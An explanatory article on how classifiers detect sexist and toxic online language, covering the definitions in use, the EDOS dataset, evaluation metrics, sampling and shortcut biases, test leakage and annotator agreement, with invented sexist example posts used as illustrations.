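# Automated detection of misogynistic and toxic online language: how classifiers perform and where they fail

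## What the classifiers look for and how they are scored

Automated detection of abusive language is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers build classifiers, which are programs that assign a text, usually a single post or comment, to a class such as "toxic" or "sexist". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, link the growth of this work to a surge in online abuse in the 2010s and to the laws that followed, such as a 2017 German law that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content.

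Platforms use classifiers to remove posts or queue them for human moderators, and publishers use them to screen reader comments. The best-known tool is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score for a short text. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Among 223 research papers that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 50 that used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, 61 to evaluate the models' output, and 83 as a baseline for other detectors.

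### Toxic, offensive, hateful, sexist

The classes overlap, but their definitions use different criteria. Toxicity depends on how a comment affects the reader. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, regardless of its target. Hartmann and colleagues note, however, that the labelling instructions behind Perspective joined the two parts of the definition with "or", so rudeness alone was enough. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which casts some doubt on the assumption that toxic comments drive people away.

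Whether language counts as offensive depends mostly on the words used. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counts any profanity as offensive, even without a target, along with open or veiled insults and threats against someone. Abusive language is a similar category, but *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) ties it more closely to the speaker's intention.

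The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech: communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. Its list of identity factors includes gender, race and religion. International human rights law has no universal definition, but the platform rules and international texts that *xList-Hate* (2026) compares share a core idea of hostile content aimed at a protected group.

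Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) give a useful working definition of sexism in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, which presents EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a dataset of 20,000 English posts released for a research competition. They call a post sexist if it contains any abuse, implicit or explicit, directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another identity, such as being Muslim. They reserve "misogyny" for expressions of hate towards women. Sexism is the broader term and includes benevolent sexism, which sounds kind or complimentary but treats women as weaker or lesser.

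Some invented posts show how the classes come apart:

- "My f***ing bus is late again" is offensive under the definition of Zampieri and colleagues. It attacks nobody, so it is neither hate speech nor sexism, and few people would leave a discussion over it.
- "Nobody wants to read your drivel, go away" is toxic, with no swear word and no reference to any group.
- "Women are happier when a man handles the money" is sexist and perfectly polite. Whether it is hate speech depends on whose definition one picks: the UN wording covers discriminatory language about a gender, while a definition that asks for hatred or an intent to humiliate would probably let it pass.
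- "I hate women, every last one of them" is all of these at once.

Researchers disagree about what terms such as "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" mean and how they relate. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, compared 23 papers and found contradictions in how they relate the terms. Pavlopoulos and colleagues treat abusive language as a kind of toxic language, while Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, treat both toxicity and abuse as kinds of offensive speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 report no definition.

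The distinction between sexism and misogyny is also unsettled. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, found that some computational papers use the two terms as synonyms, while others treat misogyny as an intense form of sexism. They also cite the philosopher Kate Manne, who argues that sexism justifies a male-dominated social order and misogyny enforces it. By Manne's definition, a post that punishes a woman for speaking up is misogynistic even if its author does not hate women.

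A classifier learns the distinctions its labellers made. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had crowd workers sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, language that was offensive but not hateful, and neither. The workers tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive. A hate speech detector trained on those labels will let a good deal of sexist abuse through, and those decisions will count as correct when it is scored against the same labels.

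### Explicit and implicit abuse

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, proposed two distinctions that much later work has adopted. Abuse can be *directed* at a particular person or *generalized* to a whole group, and it can be *explicit* or *implicit*. Explicit abuse uses language with clear potential to be abusive, such as a slur or a threat. Implicit abuse does not state the attack, so the reader has to infer that a compliment is sarcastic, that "them" means a certain ethnic group, or that a harmless-looking word is code for a slur. One of their examples is a comment praising someone's breathtaking intelligence, written in reply to a beauty contestant who had just fumbled a question.

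Sexist posts can be directed at a person or generalized, and either explicit or implicit, which gives four kinds. "Shut up, you stupid cow" is directed and explicit, while "Smile, sweetheart, the grown-ups are talking" is directed and implicit. "Women are idiots" is generalized and explicit. "Funny how meetings got longer once they hired for diversity" is generalized and implicit, and it reads as sexist only if the reader infers that the new hires were women.

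Waseem and colleagues expected implicit abuse to be harder for people to label and for programs to detect, since a list of bad words is little help in finding it. *Implicit misogyny* is implicit abuse aimed at women. The survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) reports that sexism is typically both generalized and implicit, which would put most of it in the category hardest to label and detect.

### The EDOS taxonomy

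EDOS offers a way to check that claim because its labels distinguish between kinds of sexism. Every post is labelled sexist or not sexist, and each sexist post is also assigned to one of four categories, which are divided into eleven finer types in total. Kirk and colleagues chose not to sort posts by the speaker's motive, which is hard to judge from a post on its own, or by the effect on the reader, which varies from person to person. The table lists the categories and types with the number of posts in each.

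| Category | What it covers | Finer types | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement (443) | Wishing or intending harm to women, or urging others to harm them | Threats of harm (80); incitement and encouragement of harm (363) | "Someone should post her address and see how brave she is then." |
| Derogation (2,271) | Openly insulting, demeaning or dehumanising women | Descriptive attacks (1,024); aggressive and emotive attacks (961); dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification (286) | "Women are hopeless at anything technical." |
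| Animosity (1,665) | Implicit or subtle sexism and stereotypes, including benevolent sexism | Casual use of gendered slurs, profanities and insults (910); immutable gender differences and stereotypes (596); backhanded gendered compliments (91); condescending explanations or unwelcome advice (68) | "You park really well for a girl." |
| Prejudiced discussion (475) | Denying discrimination or justifying sexist treatment | Supporting mistreatment of individual women (107); supporting systemic discrimination against women as a group (368) | "Women could run companies too, they just prefer easy jobs." |

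In all, 4,854 posts are sexist, about 24% of the dataset. More than half of these fall under threats or derogation, where the hostility is mostly in the open. So within EDOS, at least, sexism is not typically implicit. (The counts depend on where the posts came from, so they are poor evidence about sexism online in general.)

Two of the labels are easy to misread. Animosity is the category for subtle sexism, but 910 of its 1,665 posts are there for casual use of a gendered slur or insult, which is overt. A classifier could therefore do respectably on animosity as a whole and still miss most of the 159 posts labeled as compliments or condescension. The "not sexist" label can include other kinds of abuse, and annotators flagged 2,098 of its 15,146 posts as abuse of some other target, for instance as racism or antisemitism.

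Hierarchical schemes like this are common. Wang and colleagues counted 54 datasets with hierarchical labels and 34 with only a yes-or-no label, and nearly all the hierarchies begin with a yes-or-no question. Studies of sexism more often use only that first question. Of the 45 that Dutta and colleagues reviewed, 32 tested a two-way classification.

### From posts to a flag

Most of these detectors are supervised classifiers, which learn to assign labels from posts that people have already labelled. Developers rarely choose these posts at random, because abuse is so scarce in ordinary traffic that a random sample would contain very little to learn from. People label the posts according to written guidelines, usually with several people per post, and a statistic such as kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance.

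The developers then train a model on the labelled posts, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Davidson and colleagues gave their model counts of words and short word sequences. Most newer systems start from an encoder, a language model such as BERT that has already been trained on a large amount of other text and turns text into numbers. Developers then *fine-tune* the encoder, meaning they train it further on the labelled posts. A large language model (LLM), which generates text, can skip this step and answer a question about the post. This is called *zero-shot* use when the model is given no labelled examples.

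Developers hold some labelled posts back from training for testing, since a model may do well on its training posts and badly on new ones. EDOS has 14,000 posts for training, 2,000 for adjusting the model during development and 4,000 for the final test. However, the same people labelled the training and test posts under the same guidelines, so a high score means that the classifier reproduces their labels but doesn't establish that they are right.

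A classifier typically gives a new post a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a post is flagged. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents an add-on for reader comments that rejects any comment whose Perspective score exceeds a set value, 0.8 by default. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores correspond to neither severity nor agreement among annotators, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is "80% toxic" or that four readers in five would object to it.

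### Precision, recall and the trouble with accuracy

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 are sexist. The *prevalence* of sexism, its share of all posts, is 5%. A classifier flags 60 posts, with these results (such a table is a confusion matrix):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not sexist | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

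*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag: 30 of 60, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of deserving posts that received one: 30 of 50, or 0.60. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flagged every post would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but the F1 is below 0.10.

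*Accuracy* is the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, here 30 + 920 out of 1,000, or 95%. A program that never flags anything also scores 95%, because it is right about the 950 harmless posts. When nearly all posts are harmless, accuracy cannot be used to distinguish a working detector from no detector.

The usual remedy is *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with all classes weighted equally regardless of their size. F1 for the "not sexist" class in the table is about 0.97, so macro-F1 is (0.55 + 0.97) / 2 ≈ 0.76. The program that never flags anything scores 0 on the sexist class and about 0.49 overall. EDOS uses macro-F1 for this reason. A classifier that always answers "not sexist" is correct for 76% of the EDOS test posts but has a macro-F1 of 0.431, compared with 0.87 for the best entry in the competition.

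Macro-F1 still needs careful reading. With two classes, the easier one raises the average, so the classifier above has a macro-F1 of 0.76 even though it misses two in five sexist posts and half its flags are wrong. With many classes, macro-F1 is harsh because poor results on a rare class lower the score as much as poor results on a common one. Across the eleven EDOS types, the 14 test posts with condescending explanations count as much in total as the 205 descriptive attacks.

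Averages that weight classes by size can hide more of a classifier's failures on small classes than averages that weight them equally. The best model of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech, about 5% of the tweets, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Zampieri and colleagues reported both kinds of average for the task of naming an insult's target (an individual, a group or something else). Their best network scored 0.60 with classes weighted by size and 0.47 with equal weights, because it never correctly identified the "something else" class.

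All these figures apply to a single threshold. Suppose the forum lowers it so that the same classifier flags 150 posts, including 42 of the 50 sexist ones. Recall rises to 0.84, precision drops to 0.28, and accuracy falls to 88%, even though far fewer sexist posts get through. The better setting depends on what happens to flagged posts. High precision matters more if the site rejects them automatically, while more false alarms are acceptable if moderators read each one.

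*Average precision* avoids the need to choose a threshold by summarising performance across all of them, as the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, one sorts the posts from highest score to lowest and averages the precision at each sexist post. If the first, third and fourth of five posts are sexist, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.81. Posts in random order would score roughly the prevalence, about 0.05 on the forum above and 0.24 on EDOS, so an average precision of 0.30 would be far better than guessing on the forum but close to guessing on EDOS.

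## How posts are selected for training data

Training data drawn from a random sample of posts would contain sexism in its ordinary forms and proportions, but very little of it. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, found hate speech in only 0.7% of randomly chosen tweets, and Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse of all kinds may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online content.

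Three annotators read each of the 20,000 posts in EDOS. If 1% of those posts had been sexist, the annotators would have found about 200 examples in 60,000 readings. With the same mix of types of sexism as in the real dataset, about three of the 200 would have been condescending explanations, which is too few for training and far too few for testing.

Sexist comments are rarer in some countries than in others. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled comments from popular YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The share that was hostile, stereotyping or otherwise negative about a gender ranged from 2.5% in India to 9.2% in Nigeria. Even at the Nigerian rate, about nine in ten comments that annotators read would not fall into this category.

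### Where the extra examples come from

Developers therefore seek out abusive posts. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 73 used keyword searches, 26 focused on particular pages or targets, and 7 applied a cut-off to an existing model's scores. Many combined several methods.

A keyword search is easy to run and finds relevant posts at a higher rate than random sampling. In the YouTube study, 66% of the comments that matched a keyword list concerned gender, compared with 24% to 35% of randomly selected comments. But a list of slurs misses sexist posts that contain none of them, and it returns quotations and friendly uses of those words along with explicit insults. A search would find "Women are happier when a man handles the money" only if it used a word as common as "women", which would also return many harmless posts.

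These gaps carry over into the classifier. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) tested its best model on live Facebook posts and had people who knew the local context check the results. The model's most noticeable errors were flagging harmless posts that contained typical hate words and missing hateful posts that lacked them.

Searching by topic can find abusive posts that contain no slurs. A team might collect posts about immigration or women in sport because these discussions attract abuse. The resulting data includes insinuation and stereotypes, but only on the chosen topic, so it leaves out the same prejudice in posts about driving or money.

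Other teams collect posts from communities with a reputation for sexism. These posts contain plenty of it, but they also reflect the regulars' slang and favourite subjects. The data will therefore miss casual sexism from people who don't know the slang, such as members of a gardening forum. Collecting comments from users already known for abuse narrows the source further. One large dataset of Wikipedia comments began with a random sample, then added comments by users who had been blocked for personal attacks. A few people's writing habits may then come to represent abuse in general. Some teams instead monitor likely targets, such as women journalists, which favours attacks on public figures over remarks about women in general.

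The last method is to let an existing classifier pick the candidates. This overrepresents the kinds of posts the classifier already recognises, and human readers may never see the posts it scores low unless the developers keep some of them. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes using a language model to screen 77,603 YouTube comments for an Arabic sexism dataset. The model predicted that 16.8% were sexist, and the researchers raised that group's share to 41.9% of the comments they sent to annotators. The rest were comments the model had called not sexist or unclear, so annotators could find sexist comments it had missed.

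To build *MISO-BR*, a dataset of misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) used a language model to sort 614 posts from X and discarded all 259 that it classified as neutral. They acknowledge that no one checked a sample of the discarded posts, so it is unknown how many were misogynistic.

Using several models to select posts helps. For one of its test sets, *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, pooled about 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models, and half of the pool was hateful. This method still leaves out tweets that all ten models scored low.

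### How EDOS chose its 20,000 posts

Kirk and colleagues expected any single selection method to skew the data, so they combined several. They began with two pools of a million posts each.

The first pool was drawn at random from 34 million public posts written on Gab between August 2016 and October 2018. Gab is a social network that presents itself as a free-speech rival to Twitter and has many far-right users.

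For the second pool they turned to the manosphere, a loose set of anti-feminist online communities. From earlier research and online wikis they compiled a list of 81 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) likely to contain sexism, and sorted them into four groups:

- incels, or "involuntary celibates", who resent women for not giving them sex or companionship
- Men Going Their Own Way, who believe that women and feminism have corrupted society, and often advocate avoiding women altogether
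- men's rights activists, who hold that society discriminates against men
- pick-up artists, who trade techniques for seducing women

They kept the 24 subreddits with at least 100,000 comments, so that the jargon of tiny forums would not dominate, and drew 250,000 comments at random from each group. Equal quarters are a choice with consequences. Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*, found the newer communities, incels and Men Going Their Own Way, more toxic and misogynistic than the two older ones, so a different mix would have produced a different picture of sexism. (A few of the 81 subreddits exist to criticise or debate the manosphere, which at least adds some opposing voices.)

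After removing duplicates, non-English posts and posts with nothing but links or emoji, Kirk and colleagues took 10,000 posts from each pool, using six techniques:

| Technique | Posts from each pool |
|---|---|
| At least one sexist keyword, such as a gendered slur | 1,000 |
| A sexist keyword together with a topical one, such as "she" or "girl" | 1,000 |
| 100 posts from each tenth of the range of Perspective's toxicity scores | 1,000 |
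| The same, with scores from a purpose-built sexism classifier | 1,000 |
| Posts on which those two scores differ by at least 0.8 | 1,000 |
| A topical keyword combined with another Perspective score, such as "girl" with the score for identity attacks | 5,000 |

The purpose-built classifier was a BERT model trained on seven public datasets of sexism and misogyny. The fifth of the six techniques is the cleverest because it selects posts that seem toxic but not sexist, or sexist but not toxic, and these are the cases a sexism detector has to tell apart.

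The resulting 24% share of sexist posts is many times the share a random sample would contain. The other 76% also differs from ordinary conversation, because much of it comes from the same forums and matches the same searches.

The six techniques produce a less varied mixture than their number suggests. Seven in ten posts had to contain a keyword, and the purpose-built classifier was trained on older datasets, several of which had also started from keyword searches. A sexist post with no keyword and a low score from both classifiers could be selected only when the third or fourth technique sampled low-scoring posts.

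Still, the sampling effort seems to have worked. In HatEval, a 2019 competition on hate speech against women and immigrants, 89.1% of the top three systems' errors were false alarms. On EDOS, the errors shared by the best systems were more often missed sexist posts. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to the subtler posts that their sampling brought in. That is plausible, though the two competitions also differed in platform, definitions and entrants.

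### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose a team collects sexist posts by searching for arguments about a women's chess tournament, then adds posts on other subjects. The resulting dataset has 1,000 posts, 250 of them sexist. The word "chess" occurs in 95 of the sexist posts and in 5 of the other 750.

During training, a model will put a heavy weight on "chess", because that greatly reduces its errors on these posts. The word occurs in 38% of the sexist posts and 0.67% of the rest, so it is 57 times as common among the sexist ones. In a simple word-counting model, its presence multiplies the odds that a post is sexist by 57, which raises the estimated probability from 25% to 95% before the model has used any other word. Once the model classifies the chess posts correctly, further training on them changes little, so it may never learn what makes "women can't plan three moves ahead" sexist.

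Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with what the label means. Testing on held-back posts doesn't expose it, because those posts came from the same search. On them, a program that flags every mention of chess has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.38, and some of the flags counted as correct are on very subtle sexism. On a real chess forum where 2% of posts are sexist, the same program flags nearly everything, with a precision of about 0.02. It would also miss the remark about planning ahead if that remark appeared in a thread about driving.

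### Football commentators

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) ran the same word-based classifier on six abuse datasets, after reducing each dataset's labels to "abuse" and "no abuse". Three of the datasets started as roughly random samples, with more abusive posts added afterward. Posts in the other three were selected by topic or query word from the start. Wiegand and colleagues measured how explicit the abuse was by counting the abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms.

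In the first three datasets, 65% to 77% of the abuse was explicit by this measure, and the classifier's macro-F1 was between 0.83 and 0.88. In the other three, 33% to 51% was explicit, and the scores were between 0.70 and 0.80. The classifier scored lower on datasets with a smaller share of explicit abuse, except for the most widely used dataset in the field, about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy released in 2016 with the labels "sexist", "racist" and "neither". Only 44% of its abuse was explicit, but the classifier scored 0.80.

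The words most strongly associated with abuse in each dataset suggested why. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, the top ten were nearly all swear words and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the tweets were about whether women should commentate on football.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained the classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were.

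In a second experiment, deleting 25 harmless topic words from the dataset lowered macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 query words that Waseem and Hovy had searched for lowered it to 0.76. Both drops are small compared with the football result. But the 25 words came only from the 100 most strongly associated ones, and deleting words doesn't stop a classifier from recognising authors, which turned out to matter more.

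Selecting by topic may be less harmful in general than this one dataset suggests. The six datasets came from different websites, so their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed that difficulty by drawing both kinds of sample from the same source. Among Wikipedia comments, F1 on the abusive class was 0.66 for random samples and 0.52 for samples selected by topic. Among comments on news sites, the figures were 0.34 and 0.29. So topic selection did make abuse harder to detect, but changing the source made a larger difference than changing the sampling method. (Their experiment measured how hard the samples were, and did not look for shortcuts like "football".)

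### Two prolific authors and a leaky test

Papers published in 2017 and 2018 reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 for two neural-network systems on the same tweets, at a time when large platforms were having little success with automatic detection. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) reran the code of both systems in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* and found that each had in effect been trained on its test tweets.

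The first system worked in two stages. A network learned to turn words into numbers useful for the task, and a separate program then used those numbers to classify tweets. The developers kept the test tweets out of the second stage only, so the network had already learned from the test tweets' labels. When Arango and colleagues kept the test tweets out of both stages, macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.73.

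The second system's dataset included three copies of each hateful tweet, a common way to compensate for a rare class. But the tweets were copied before the test set was split off, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. If 15% of the data goes into the test set, a hateful tweet there has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of having at least one identical copy in the training data. When the split was made first, macro-F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

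Even the corrected scores were too high. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues could still retrieve. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that could only recognise these two users would score 0.87.

They therefore split the tweets again so that no user appeared in both training and test data. Macro-F1 dropped to 0.44 for the first system and 0.35 for the second, and F1 on the hateful class dropped to 0.24 and 0.07. Some of this drop probably occurred because training mostly on two people's tweets gave the models few examples of how other people express hate. Either way, the original scores were very weak evidence of how well the systems could detect hate speech from anyone else.

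To correct this, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues. When trained and tested on separate users, the two systems then scored 0.78 and 0.76. However, nearly half of the hateful tweets now came from a source that contributed no harmless ones, so a model could improve its score by recognising the source. This can't explain the whole improvement, since both systems also did better on a third dataset.

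### What later datasets fixed

The leaks in testing were mistakes that are easy to avoid. Kirk and colleagues removed duplicates before sampling, and competitors received the EDOS test posts without labels.

Author bias is harder to rule out. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* advised dataset makers to limit each user's contribution, check which topics their posts cover, and start from a random sample before adding abusive posts. Kirk and colleagues stored no information about users in EDOS, for privacy reasons, so nobody can tell from the dataset whether a few prolific users wrote many of its sexist posts, or repeat the test with separate users.

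To reduce topic bias, Wiegand and colleagues recommended adding random posts that contain the suspicious word. If the chess team added 300 ordinary posts about chess, 95 of the 400 chess posts (24%) would be sexist, compared with 19% of the whole dataset. The word would then be almost useless for predicting whether a post is sexist.

Not every recent dataset applies these lessons. About 60% of the 896 texts in the Brazilian dataset come from an older collection, including the 81 harmless texts that Passos and colleagues added to balance the classes. The posts from X came from searches for misogynistic terms and contribute more of the misogynistic texts. A model can therefore classify some texts correctly just by recognizing their source. The placeholder that replaces usernames is a second shortcut. People address their attacks to someone, so it is the most frequent token in the misogynistic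 texts. Passos and colleagues report both problems. They have not yet measured the effect of the source, but they label every text with its source so that others can.

The YouTube study used a better design. For each country, Koch and colleagues combined 1,500 comments found by keyword (at most 20 per keyword), 1,500 random comments, and 200 that matched no keyword. This let them test whether their classifiers had merely learned the search terms. The best trained classifier for detecting whether a comment refers to gender had a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the full dataset and 0.84 on the random comments alone, so it had not merely learned the terms. Judging whether such a comment was negative, neutral or positive was harder, with a macro-F1 of 0.67 on the full dataset and 0.64 on the random comments.

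## How annotators label posts and what their disagreement does to training

Annotators often disagree about which posts are sexist. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (Deligianni, Horne and Doumas, 2026) reports that 85% of the disagreements over Waseem and Hovy's tweets concerned sexism. Waseem and Hovy attributed many of these to differing opinions about what sexism is. A team can try to remove such differences with stricter rules, or it can record them and pass them on to the classifier.

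### Strict rules or the annotator's own view

For EDOS, Kirk and colleagues wanted annotators to apply the guidelines regardless of their own beliefs, and wrote definitions, examples and notes on borderline cases. They hired 19 women who had each passed a test on 200 posts covering all eleven types of sexism. In pilot runs, ordinary crowd workers had labeled posts less consistently.

Three annotators labelled each post. If they did not all agree on whether it was sexist, an expert decided. For the finer categories, an expert decided only when no two annotators agreed. The four experts were two of the paper's authors and the two most experienced annotators.

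Kirk and colleagues chose women as annotators, partly to reduce bias and partly to involve the people whom sexism harms. All the annotators lived in the UK, and of the 12 who answered a survey, 11 were 30 or younger and 7 had been targets of online sexism. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that any classifier trained on EDOS will inherit the values of these women and of the people who wrote the guidelines. Expert review also missed some labelling mistakes. When two of the researchers reread 100 test posts on which all ten top systems had disagreed with the label, they decided that 24 of the labels were wrong.

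*Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022) took the opposite approach and had eight annotators rate comments from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme) according to their own perception. Their guidelines described the main kinds of sexism but gave no exact definition of misogyny. The researchers treated disagreement over whether a comment was misogynistic at all as more serious than any disagreement over how bad it was. To find the most disputed comments in a first batch of 100, they counted the gap between "none" and "mild" as 4 and the gap between "mild" and "extreme" as only 3.

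In *BiaSWE*, Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. Seven Swedish experts from universities and civil society agreed on a definition of misogyny, applied it to 450 forum posts, and then rated severity using their own judgment. They met early on to discuss their disagreements, but no one overruled another's labels. In 139 cases, every expert who read the post called it misogynistic, and in 243 at least one did. Misogynistic posts therefore make up 31% of the dataset if the label must be unanimous, or 54% if one vote is enough.

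Which approach is better depends on what the labels are for. Strict guidelines suit a platform that needs to know whether its written rule covers a post, because annotators' personal convictions don't answer that question. They are of little use to a researcher who wants to know how readers react, because they train annotators to give the same answer. The choice also determines what a dissenting vote means. Under strict guidelines it may be a mistake, while in the German project it is evidence of how readers differ.

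### What the guidelines include

Even with strict rules, someone has to decide what the rules cover. Deligianni and colleagues object that many guidelines define misogyny by what an author is trying to achieve, such as discrediting or dominating a woman, which forces annotators to guess at intentions. Their own guidelines describe beliefs that psychologists have studied. Besides openly hostile and benevolent sexism, these include the beliefs that men and women differ by nature in their abilities, that equality has already been achieved, and that feminism now oppresses men. (They use "sexism" and "misogyny" interchangeably.)

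They compared these guidelines with an earlier set by Guest and colleagues (2021), which mostly covers hostile sexism, by giving each set to three large language models. The models then classified Reddit posts from both projects, with these F1 scores:

| Guidelines in the prompt | Posts labelled under the new guidelines | Posts labelled by Guest and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47–0.53 | 0.71–0.90 |
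| Guest and colleagues | 0.44–0.47 | 0.90–0.93 |
| The new guidelines | 0.57–0.60 | 0.82–0.90 |

Each dataset was easiest to reproduce with the guidelines its own annotators had used. This is good evidence that the two projects labelled different things under the same name, but it doesn't show which was right.

For a third test, Deligianni and colleagues adapted 93 statements from a standard questionnaire on sexist attitudes and took the labels from the questionnaire instead of from annotators. All three models did better with the new guidelines than with the older ones, but one did better still with no guidelines (0.77, against 0.61 with the new ones). The new guidelines also had an advantage in this test because they draw on the same theory as the questionnaire.

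### What kappa measures

Teams usually summarise how well their annotators agree with kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For MISO-BR, the Brazilian dataset, three non-specialist annotators judged whether each of 816 texts was misogynistic. They were unanimous on 687 and split two to one on the other 129.

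Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label. Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs agree on each of the 687 unanimous texts, and one of the three agrees on each of the 129 split texts, so observed agreement is (687 + 129/3) / 816 = 0.8946.

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as the real annotators. If a share p of the labels is "misogynistic", two random labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)². In MISO-BR p is about 0.54, which gives 0.5029. So

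kappa = (0.8946 − 0.5029) / (1 − 0.5029) ≈ 0.79

On a widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement.

If only 10% of the labels had been "misogynistic" and the annotators had agreed just as often, chance agreement would have been 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, because two people who each say "no" 90% of the time will usually match by chance. Kappa would have fallen to (0.8946 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.41, which is "moderate" on the same scale. Passos and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their kappa with those from datasets sampled differently.

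Deligianni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 and describe it as notably higher than is usual for misogyny, citing the 0.484 of Guest and colleagues among others. But these two kappas aren't directly comparable, because 43% of the posts in the newer dataset were misogynistic, against about 10% in the older one. Calculating from the kappa formula, annotators gave matching labels about 84% of the time in the newer dataset and about 90% in the older one. Raw agreement isn't a fair basis for comparison either, since it is easy to agree that a harmless post is harmless. Researchers would have to try both sets of guidelines on the same posts to find out which produces more consistent labels.

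Kappa also varies within a dataset. Guest and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.559 for gendered slurs but only 0.145 for personal attacks on individual women. Some of this gap could be due to the rarity of personal attacks, which lowers kappa for the reason just given. But personal attacks are also hard to judge, because the annotator must decide whether an insult to one woman has anything to do with her being a woman. The annotators of MISO-BR split two to one over "Que mulher besta!!" (roughly "What a silly woman!!"), and Passos and colleagues think either reading is defensible. The annotators' other disagreements were mostly over ironic uses of stereotypes and posts that quoted someone else's misogyny.

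Dutta and colleagues suggest that a long list of categories also makes agreement harder, because annotators bring different experiences and values to each one. They describe a project that addressed this with several rounds of discussion and an "unclear" label for posts annotators couldn't agree on.

### What annotators' gender and beliefs change

If sexism is partly a matter of opinion, the labels should depend on who gives them. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They hired 43 crowd workers in the UK, 19 women and 24 men, to relabel 1,200 posts from EDOS and 400 from the dataset of Guest and colleagues. Up to 23 workers labelled each post, using the relevant parts of the original guidelines.

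The workers also filled in three short questionnaires from social psychology. The first measured right-wing authoritarianism, which is associated with cultural conservatism and attachment to tradition. The second measured social dominance orientation, or approval of hierarchies between groups. The third measured hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to policies that improve women's position and the belief that feminism has disadvantaged men.

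The table gives the results as odds of answering "sexist". The p-value, corrected for the number of comparisons, is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Comparison | Odds of answering "sexist" | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| High against moderate authoritarianism | 14 times as high | 0.039 |
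| Very high against moderate authoritarianism | 2.1 times as high | 0.82 |
| High against moderate social dominance | 0.18 times as high | 0.039 |
| High against moderate neosexism | 0.21 times as high | 0.039 |
| Men against women | 3.2 times as high | 0.073 |

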